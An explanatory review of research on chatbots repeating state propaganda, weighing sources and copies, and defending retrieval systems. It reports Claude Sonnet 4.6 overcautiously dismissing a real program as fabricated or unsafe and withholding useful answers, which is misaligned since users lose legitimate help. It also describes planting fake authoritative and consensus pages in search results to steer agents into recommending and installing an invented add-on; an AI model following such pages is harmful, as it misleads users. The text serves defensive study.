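Comparisons within a single audit are the best evidence that the choice of questions matters, because the systems and the scoring stay the same. An Institute for Strategic Dialogue audit of four chatbots adds to the results from Alyukov and from Greene and Shapiro. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The share was just over 10 per cent for neutral questions and about 25 per cent for manipulative ones, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*, so wording alone can apparently more than double the rate.

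Much of the difference between GDI's 70 per cent and Greene and Shapiro's 10 per cent comes from how each defined failure. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer then cast doubt on it. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI's 70 per cent includes this answer, although it is close to the best a system can give when few reliable pages address the question.

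GDI also reports that, of the claims they repeated, Claude presented 28 per cent as true and Mistral 48 per cent. Multiplied by the shares above, these figures mean that Claude presented a claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers and Mistral in about 34 per cent. By this stricter definition, which is closer to Greene and Shapiro's, the gap shrinks from at least sevenfold to between two- and fourfold.

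Thin coverage probably explains much of what remains, but GDI asked no well-covered questions for comparison. The models and the number of separate questions also differ. GDI put the Volnoye question to Mistral eight times and got four kinds of answer, from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If it repeated every question eight times, its 128 answers per model came from only 16 questions, and a few unusual claims could change the result substantially. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) criticises earlier audits for relying on so few questions and not explaining how they chose them.

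The choice of claims cannot explain the difference between NewsGuard's failure rate of 33 per cent and Alyukov's 5 per cent. Five of Alyukov's questions came from NewsGuard and produced 160 answers. At NewsGuard's failure rate, about 54 of those would have been false, but Alyukov and colleagues found only 21 false answers in their whole study. They asked for a plain yes or no, while two of NewsGuard's three wordings pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, and NewsGuard tested more chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions.

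The ranking of the systems also depends on the measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. But GDI found that Claude flagged or contradicted only 60 per cent of the claims it repeated. Perhaps Claude corrects propaganda well when it can find a correction, which would fit the data void explanation, but neither audit tests this.

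These figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary user will read propaganda, which depends on how often people ask about such claims. Only the AI companies have the data to measure that. If one in 500 questions about the war falls into a void and a chatbot gets 30 per cent of those wrong, voids would cause 6 wrong answers in every 10,000 questions about the war. The rate would be much higher for people checking a rumour they have just seen on social media.

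### Excluding known sites

An exclusion list, unlike an approved list, lets the system read anything except the listed sites. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that guardrails built from two of its datasets "completely eliminated" false claims from answers about a set of Russian falsehoods. The ten leading chatbots had repeated those claims in one answer out of five. NewsGuard sells such data. A filter also works best on claims its makers have already catalogued, much as models did well on PolitiFact's claims when they could read PolitiFact's verdicts. It is unclear how the filters would handle a new claim.

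GDI's own test was less encouraging. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, each with and without the list. Excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show an effect either way). Excluding unreliable pages does not add reliable ones to the results, and other sites may repeat the same story.

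Propagandists can also move to new addresses. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes how RT and Sputnik evade the EU's ban by putting identical copies of their sites on domains not yet blocked. The 437 links that Demos found would create a similar problem for whoever maintains the list. No list would have stopped Germain, because nobody had a reason to include Germain's personal website.

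The main drawback of excluding sources is that the system can no longer explain where a claim comes from. Claude could trace every report on Volnoye to Russia's defence ministry only because it had read the state media. With those sites blocked, it might have found nothing, or only a blog that repeated the claim without naming the ministry. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposes giving state-controlled media lower priority, which would keep some of this information as long as the system could still read those outlets. GDI itself sees no harm in citing a sanctioned site if the answer names it and puts the claim in context.

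### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer a question when it detects that few reliable pages address it. In August 2024, chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the questions in NewsGuard's regular tests on false claims in the news and repeated the false claim in 18 per cent, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. A year later they declined none and repeated the claim in 35 per cent. In the meantime, developers had given them web access and made them less likely to refuse.

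The share of answers that neither refused nor repeated the false claim also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent, although many headlines treated the change as a doubling of falsehood. In effect, for every 31 questions that chatbots stopped declining, they gave 17 more false answers and 14 more acceptable ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise notes that the changes made chatbots more useful and accurate for some questions. Whether the earlier refusals were better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. For a question about a drug dose, most people would presumably prefer a refusal.

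Refusals are also easy to abuse. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Reliable pages about those subjects may exist, but a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the evidence is missing or the developer would rather not discuss it.

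A blanket refusal also doesn't tell the user that the system found no independent source. Claude's answer on Volnoye did include this. So did ChatGPT's answer in NPR's test, which said that the number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president appeared to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could send the chatbot a warning when few reliable pages answer a query. Some search engines already show such warnings to people, though not consistently.

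The warning has to come early enough for people to read it. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat after so much repetition may not be the loophole that companies think it is.

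After NPR shared questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Microsoft stopped Bing from generating summaries for them. This prevents the same errors, but people who ask those questions get only the ordinary search results. A published fact-check would help every system that can find it, and Wack and other researchers found that such articles may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data.

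## How models choose between authority and agreement

A published fact-check helps only if the model gives it more weight than the false pages it also reads. When documents conflict, a model can side with the more authoritative source or with the answer that more documents support. Developers rarely write a rule for this, so the choice mostly depends on tendencies the model learned in training. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured those tendencies by keeping the claims the same and changing who made them or how many times they appeared.

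### Which sources carry more weight

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of short tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. Nothing it had learned in training could help, because the subjects did not exist. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, first with no sources named and then with each table attributed to an invented source. The difference is the effect of the sources:

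$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50 per cent without sources, and 65 per cent when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user. The sources have then moved the model 15 percentage points towards the agency's answer. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position alone.

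All 13 models preferred a table with a source to a table without one. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. They behaved as if they had a rough list of approved sources, though nobody had given them one.

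Models have similar preferences among real outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to pick one of three articles about each of 3,855 events. The three came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the larger models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. The experiment did not test whether the models preferred more accurate outlets, which would be a useful preference.

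Some of these preferences depend on how the name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons under its ordinary name, but in only 53 per cent under its account name on X.

### One weak source, repeated

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether agreement could overturn the ranking. They gave the models one answer from a government agency and another from social media users. They presented the social media answer in three ways and measured how far each moved the models, compared with a single user and a single table.

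| How the social media answer appeared | Users | Copies of the table | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

All the models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, but they kept the government's answer when two users shared a single copy. With two users, adding a second copy of the table moved the models 27.7 points toward the social media answer. Adding a second user when there were already two copies moved them only 3.9 points.

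Siding with two users against an agency can be reasonable. Suppose each user, like the earlier source, is right 70 per cent of the time and spreads errors over ten wrong answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 23. By the same calculation, an agency that is right 95 per cent of the time has a ratio of 190. One user who contradicts the agency has an 11 per cent chance of being right, but two independent users who agree have a 74 per cent chance. If one user posts the same claim twice, the chance stays at 11 per cent.

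These models switched for two users, but they also switched for the duplicate post, and they mostly disregarded the second user when the layout printed the table only once to save space. A model that switched for two users and ignored the duplicate post could have been weighing the evidence well.

An instruction to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and made a frozen copy of it, the teacher, and a trainable copy, the student. The teacher always saw each table once. The student saw the same prompt, and also a version in which one of the tables appeared twice. Training pushed the student's probabilities towards the teacher's in both cases by making this quantity small:

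$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}(\text{teacher}_{\text{once}} \,\|\, \text{student}_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\, D_{KL}(\text{teacher}_{\text{once}} \,\|\, \text{student}_{\text{repeated}})$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences among sources, and the second penalises the model for changing its answer because of a copy.

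The researchers combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility. When the model chose between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source (21.5 points out of 29.6). When the choice was between the government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training examples included only newspapers and named people, so what the model learned carried over to other kinds of source.

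The method makes a model follow its own ranking even if that ranking is bad, so a captured agency would keep its advantage. It is also unclear whether the method works outside these tables. A builder could simply group exact copies before the model reads them, but copies on the web are rarely exact.

### Recognising the better source and acting on it

A model can identify which kinds of source are reliable and still repeat a claim from an unreliable one. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction, with instructions to disregard untrustworthy ones. All the models could identify the better sources. But when the only relevant document was fan fiction, OpenAI's o3 repeated its figure 99.8 per cent of the time instead of declining to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 71.3 per cent of the time. When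 an encyclopedia contradicted the fan fiction, o3 gave the wrong figure or none in only 2.8 per cent of cases, which suggests that it could use the difference in quality when a better source was available.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured recognition and use separately in more recent models. In their 500 invented scenarios, observers report on something such as the location of an object. For the main comparison, two observers disagree, and the prompt gives their track records: one was right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. One request asks which observer has the better record. A separate request, which doesn't include the model's earlier answer, asks which report to accept. The researchers then exchange the two records, leave everything else alone and ask again. If the second observer supports answer B, the effect of the exchange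 is

$$\Delta = P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{B's observer has 7/8}) - P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{B's observer has 4/8})$$

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and a model that ignores the records scores 0.

To measure the effect of independence, they compared versions of a scenario in which the reports came from separate original observations with versions in which all the reports came from the same observation. The score is again the change in how often the model chose B. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, from the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

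| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

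The last two columns show how the models choose between centralised trust and distributed verification. GPT-6 Sol went with the source that had earned more trust. GPT-5.4, from the same company, hardly reacted to earned trust but reacted strongly to whether the reports had separate origins, which is what makes agreement worth counting. Claude Opus 4.7 made substantial use of both cues and Qwen3.8-27B of neither, though all six models could identify the better record almost every time.

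GPT-6 Sol could score 100 without extreme faith in track records, because any system that always picks the likelier answer would do so, even if the records changed the odds only slightly. Here they make a fair difference. On a question with two possible answers, an observer who is right four times in eight does no better than chance. If we cautiously put the other observer's reliability at 80 per cent, rather than the 87.5 per cent implied by seven out of eight, that observer's answer is 80 per cent likely to be right. If nothing else separates the two reports, following the better record every time is sensible. Zhang and colleagues do not score either answer as correct, but by this calculation GPT-5.4 was ignoring useful evidence that it had already recognised.

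GPT-6 Sol's 0.7 is also easy to misread, because the test of independence varied track records too, and those moved the model's choices by 94.3 points. Independence could therefore have an average effect of at most 5.7 points, however well the model understands it. In another test, two messengers passed on reports, and the researchers changed only whether the reports came from one original record or two. Separate records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. GPT-6 Sol can evidently use independence, but it prioritized track records when both were available.

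Changing how the evidence is presented, and adding instructions for weighing it, can change these habits. Track records initially had an effect of only 1.0 point on Qwen3.5-27B. When the researchers restated the relevant facts in plain prose, the effect rose to 25.6 points. When they organised the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence, it rose to 64.4 points. The records never shifted a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by more than 0.6 points, but the rule did make it more sensitive to whether sources were independent. When a trusted record settled the question outright, all the models in this part of the study still answered correctly every time.

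Models may follow an instruction to use a cue more easily than an instruction to ignore one. Khan and colleagues found that instructions did not stop models from favouring certain news outlets, but when they told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it picked the cheapest Amazon seller in 70 per cent of cases, up from 48.4 per cent.

### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain authority from the way it writes. This is subtler than the open claim of authority in the tests where a note presented a wrong answer as verified. For *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace chats in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and asked six models for their own estimates. One source, an analyst, described a plausible method. In some versions the analyst added valid statistics, and in others the analyst added statistics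 that the method could not have produced.

In one example, the analyst reports that 75 per cent of customers stay, based on a sample of 2,400, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 per cent. A confidence interval shows how far chance in the sampling could plausibly have moved the result. For a percentage, its usual half-width is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.0173$$

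or 1.73 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7 per cent. The analyst's interval extends only 0.03 points each way, which makes it about 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the sample would have to be more than 3,300 times larger to justify it. That would be about eight million customers.

When the models had only the analyst's message and a request to review its statistics, they identified this particular flaw in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. To measure the analyst's influence in the chat, Pradhan and Goley calculated

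$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ the analyst's and $c$ the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In one chat, the others averaged about 82 per cent and the analyst gave 49 per cent, with an equally absurd interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval seemed "unrealistically precise", then settled on 52 to 55 per cent, a score between 0.82 and 0.91.

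Giving weight to a good method is reasonable, especially when nobody else in the chat offers one. Impossible statistics, however, should if anything have reduced the analyst's influence. Instead, when the analyst was alone against the other three, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones, on average across all six models and three subjects.

That average combines very different results for different subjects, and there are better examples of the problem than the confidence interval. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the total influence of all four sources. In the customer chats, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst a 60 per cent share when the message described only the method, 72 per cent when it added valid statistics, and 60 per cent when it added the impossible interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 44, 66 and 44. For both models,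 the analyst's share was therefore the same with the impossible interval as with the method alone.

Estimates of disease prevalence provide better evidence for the claim. The impossible statistic there was a correlation of 0.97, higher than the quality of the measurements allowed. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw in 96 per cent of its reviews, but in the chats it gave the analyst a share of 84 per cent when the correlation was impossible and 75 per cent when it was valid. In the third subject, marketing, no model found the flaw in more than 23 per cent of reviews, so missing it in a chat is little evidence that a model failed to use something it knew.

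Pradhan and Goley looked for the missing check in two open models using probes, simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activations. When the analyst's message stood alone, probes trained on one subject could usually tell valid from impossible statistics in another, with an average score of almost 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source chats, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, though a probe for whether the method suited the task still worked. The result fits a model that registers the style of a competent analysis without checking its arithmetic, but the models may have stored information about the numbers in a form that these probes could not read.

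Prompts helped some models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, although Pradhan and Goley concluded that their checklist, which named the exact flaws to look for, produced blanket scepticism instead of discernment. The checklist cut the influence score for GPT-5.4 by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.04 when they were valid. A simpler instruction to check the statistics cut Claude Opus 4.5's scores by 0.24 and 0.05. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion fits other models better. With the checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost much of its trust in valid statistics too, and Qwen 32B became more trusting of both kinds.

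### Invented authority and invented agreement

An attacker who plants pages in search results can imitate a respected institution, a crowd of separate reviewers, or both at once. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, using a test called SearchGEO. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and placed pages promoting an invented brand among saved copies of real search results. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the brand.

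A single page with false institutional credentials succeeded in 14.2 per cent of cases on average. False consensus, in which several pages appeared to agree independently, succeeded in 24.8 per cent. Pages that combined both tactics and cited one another succeeded in 37.2 per cent. The citations should have counted against the pages, since they show that one page depends on another. But the comparison between authority and agreement is not quite fair, because the false-authority attack used only one of the ten search results, while the other two attacks used three each.

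An attack's success depended more on the model than on the type of attack. Across all the attacks, including technical tricks that mostly failed, the success rate ranged from 0 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash. False consensus alone fooled Gemini 3 Flash 72.7 per cent of the time. The same model was the most accurate of the six chatbots tested on BBC news questions, so a model that answers accurately from honest pages can still be easy to deceive.

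These rates apply only when the attacker's pages are already in the search results, so they overstate the risk for an ordinary question. But they also understate it in one way, because they leave out answers that moved well towards the attacker's position without recommending the brand. Such answers made up 15 per cent of the combined attack's apparent failures.

Chen and colleagues gave three models a prompt that told them to examine sources and look for independent confirmation. The prompt reduced the success rate for all three, from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7.

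A model can also avoid every attack by rejecting anything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues tested for this with ten requests to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. When all the search results were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the requests, and in eight cases it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. But when the results included planted pages about an invented add-on, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it.

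GPT-5.4 mini had fallen for only 0.8 per cent of the attacks in the main test, so its caution about unfamiliar brands didn't extend to software. Claude Sonnet 4.6's excessive caution was narrower than the ten requests suggest. It made no false rejections in 11 checks on other software. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the add-on would only read information, the model stopped dismissing the program but still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. These numbers are small, but a model that never recommends anything new would get the best score on a test that counts only successful attacks.

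### Why repetition swayed some models and not others

Schuster and colleagues found that a second copy of a table changed the answers of all 13 models. Chen and colleagues found that giving Gemini 3 Flash two or three copies of the same falsely authoritative page, rather than one, had almost no effect. When they used different pages that supported the same false claim, the success rate rose from 39 per cent with one page to 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three.

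Part of the conflict may come from small samples. Each SearchGEO percentage is based on about 44 questions, so a rate near 27 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Copies could have had a modest effect that the test missed. The copied page also differed in content from the consensus pages, so repeating one of the consensus pages would have been a cleaner comparison.

The tasks were also very different. Duplicating one of two tables raises the weak source's share of the documents from a half to two-thirds, while two extra copies among ten search results raise it from a tenth to three-tenths and leave seven genuine pages. Schuster and colleagues asked about invented subjects, so the model had no other information about them, whereas Gemini 3 Flash could compare the invented brand with real ones it knew from training. Schuster's team also measured shifts in probability, which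 can reveal an influence too weak to change a written recommendation.

Newer training may have helped the Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' study resist repetition, since they come from a different generation than those Schuster and colleagues tested. Schuster and colleagues also made their models answer without reasoning first, but this is a less convincing explanation. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models answered without a reasoning stage too, and repeating a report moved the three 27-billion-parameter ones by only 2.0, 4.3 and −7.0 points. Size alone can't explain the difference either, since the models that followed the duplicate table had up to 72 billion parameters.

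However, not all newer models resist repetition. In the same test, it moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17.3 points. It moved GPT-6 Sol by 23.0 points in the opposite direction, apparently away from the repeated report. If so, GPT-6 Sol treated the duplicate as a reason for suspicion, which is also a mistake when the duplicate is innocent, such as a news agency story that several papers carry.

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. The researchers repeated an assertion up to 1,000 times in a single prompt to six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some answers changed almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about how these models work, the effect of repetition must level off. A model combines information from earlier text as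 a weighted average, so more identical copies can take up a larger share of that average but cannot push it past a fixed limit. Whether repetition can change the answer before reaching that limit depends on the question and the model.

Hu and colleagues conclude that repetition does not work like accumulating evidence, which is somewhat reassuring if an attacker can make unlimited copies. But an effect that levels off after two copies is still harmful if the second copy changes the answer. Their models were small and answered a single prompt, so we can't infer from their results where the limit lies for a commercial system that runs its own searches. Testing Gemini 3 Flash on Schuster and colleagues' tables would be an easy way to find out whether the models or the tasks account for most of the disagreement.

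## Methods for combining sources that may copy one another

Instructions and retraining only partly stop a model from counting copies as evidence. A system can also weigh its sources before the model writes an answer. Database researchers worked on how to do this long before today's chatbots, because websites were already spreading one another's false reports. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

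### Estimating trust and truth together

Truth discovery estimates which sources are reliable and which claims are probably true when neither is known in advance. It guesses how reliable each source is, uses those estimates to score the claims, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats until the scores and estimates stop changing much.

One of the earliest methods is TruthFinder, from *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007). It alternates between two rules. A claim's confidence $s(f)$ depends on the trust $t(w)$ of every source $w$ that makes the claim, and a source's trust is the average confidence of its claims:

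$$s(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\sigma(f)}}, \quad \sigma(f) = -\sum_{w \text{ asserts } f} \ln\bigl(1-t(w)\bigr), \qquad t(w) = \text{average of } s(f) \text{ over the claims of } w$$

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the sources' chances of being wrong, which treats them as independent. The factor $\gamma$, usually 0.3, reduces the total to allow for some copying. The full method also lets similar claims support each other.

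*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a small example in which five sources state where five computer scientists work. Errors are in italics.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | *Berkeley* | MIT | MIT | *Microsoft* |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* |
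| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | *AT&T* | *BEA* | *BEA* | *BEA* |
| Halevy | Google | Google | *Washington* | *Washington* | *Washington* |

Source A is right about everyone. Sources D and E copied from C, and E introduced a mistake of its own. Because D and E repeat C's errors, a majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

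Suppose every source starts with a trust of 0.9. Three sources place DeWitt at Wisconsin, which gives that claim a confidence of 0.89. Two place him at Microsoft Research, which gives that claim a confidence of 0.80. A's five claims have confidences of 0.89, 0.80, 0.97, 0.67 and 0.80, so its new trust is 0.82. Four of C's claims have a confidence of 0.89 and the other has 0.97, so its new trust is 0.90. After one round, A, the only source without errors, ranks below all three sources that make C's errors.

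In the second round A's support is worth less, so confidence in Microsoft Research falls to 0.73 while confidence in Wisconsin stays at 0.88. Trust in A drops again, to 0.78. The copies win because each one raises confidence in the others' claims, and the method then treats that confidence as a good track record. Dong and colleagues confirm that TruthFinder accepts all of C's claims in this example.

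### How shared errors reveal copying

Two students who both answer a question correctly may simply have studied. If they both give the same strange wrong answer, one probably copied, because a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. Dong and colleagues turn this into a calculation. For two sources that share $k_t$ true values and $k_f$ false ones, and differ on $k_d$, the odds that one copied from the other are

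$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t} \times \left(\frac{cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f} \times (1-c)^{k_d}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of copying before we look at the data, $\varepsilon$ is how often a source errs when it works alone, $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers, and $c$ is the share of a copier's values that it copies. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $n = 100$ and $c = 0.8$, each shared truth multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each disagreement by 0.2, and each shared error by about 400. Ten shared truths raise the odds about sixfold, while two shared errors raise them about 160,000-fold.

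The calculation depends on which values are false, which is what the method is meant to determine, so it too works in rounds. Dong and colleagues' first round uses only how much the sources overlap. It gives a 99 per cent probability of copying among C, D and E, but also an 87 per cent probability for A and B, which share three values.

The method then counts votes, reducing each one by the chance that the source copied it. C's vote for Washington counts as 1, the next as $1 - 0.8 \times 0.99$, or about 0.2, and the last as about 0.04, for a total of 1.25. Google narrowly wins with 1.3 votes from A and B. Under these provisional answers, A and B share only true values, so their probability of copying falls to 18 per cent and Google's count rises to 1.85.

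This corrects DeWitt and Halevy but not Carey, because UC Irvine and AT&T have one vote each and BEA still has 1.25 votes. Dong and colleagues therefore also weight each source by its estimated accuracy. Source A gains weight from its other answers, and UC Irvine overtakes BEA in the fourth round. The table compares the two methods on the same data.

| Source | Actually correct | TruthFinder's trust, round 1 | Round 2 | Accuracy with copy detection, round 1 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
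|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| B | 60% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| C | 40% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| D | 40% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| E | 20% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The improvement on real data was smaller. Dong and colleagues took listings of 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookshops. The listings often disagreed about who wrote a book, and the team checked each method's answers for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote was right for 71 books, TruthFinder for 83, and the new method for 87. The new method was right for 89 when it also allowed for similar spellings, as TruthFinder does.

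The bookshops also illustrate a risk of centralised trust. Dong and colleagues identified ten shops that each had more than ten likely copiers. Most were large shops of the sort that someone drawing up an approved list might choose. A majority vote among the ten was right only 58 per cent of the time, although few of them may have listed some of the books.

Weighting sources by accuracy can make results worse if the method ignores copying. In simulations where 80 per cent of the sources were copiers, TruthFinder and a similar method, neither of which detects copying, did worse than a plain majority vote.

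Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate falsification against 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not overturn a single true value. But six were enough when they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when their leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80 per cent of its remaining answers, which gave them a good track record. Falsifying five values took more than 700 of this last kind, because each additional shared false value makes the copying easier to detect.

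The method needs sources that answer many of the same questions. Two bookshops may list hundreds of the same books, whereas ten pages from a web search often have only one relevant claim each, which is too little to reveal a pattern. A search company could compare publishers using years of their articles, but a new site has no such history.

A shared error is also weaker evidence of copying when that error is common. If half of all errors about Saturn's moons are the same outdated total, two pages are only about eight times as likely to share it when one copied the other as when both worked independently, instead of 400 times. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for cases where some errors are more common than others, but someone still has to estimate how common each error is.

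In 2015 *Knowledge-Based Trust*, by a Google team led by Dong, applied truth discovery to the web. Programs extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages, and the team used them to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The programs often misread pages, so the team estimated separately whether a page made a claim and whether the claim was true. These scores had little in common with PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The project remained research. The team listed copying between sites as an unsolved problem because copy detection did not yet work for billions of sources.

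### Answering from each passage separately

Language models add a difficulty that bookshop listings don't have. When a model reads ten passages together, one of them can change how it treats the other nine, for example by containing an instruction to ignore them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RobustRAG that prevents this. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved documents.) The model answers the question from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers, so a malicious passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

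For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages. Of the nine genuine passages, six support one answer, two support another and one doesn't help. The attacker can only raise the runner-up from two votes to three, so the answer with six wins no matter what the malicious passage contains. If the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker has passages, the result is guaranteed, even against an attacker who knows exactly how the system works.

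Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and has the model write a final answer from the keywords that appear in enough of the answers. Another version has the model read each passage separately and, at every step of writing, adds up the probabilities it assigns to the next token. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total, which limits what an attacker can do.

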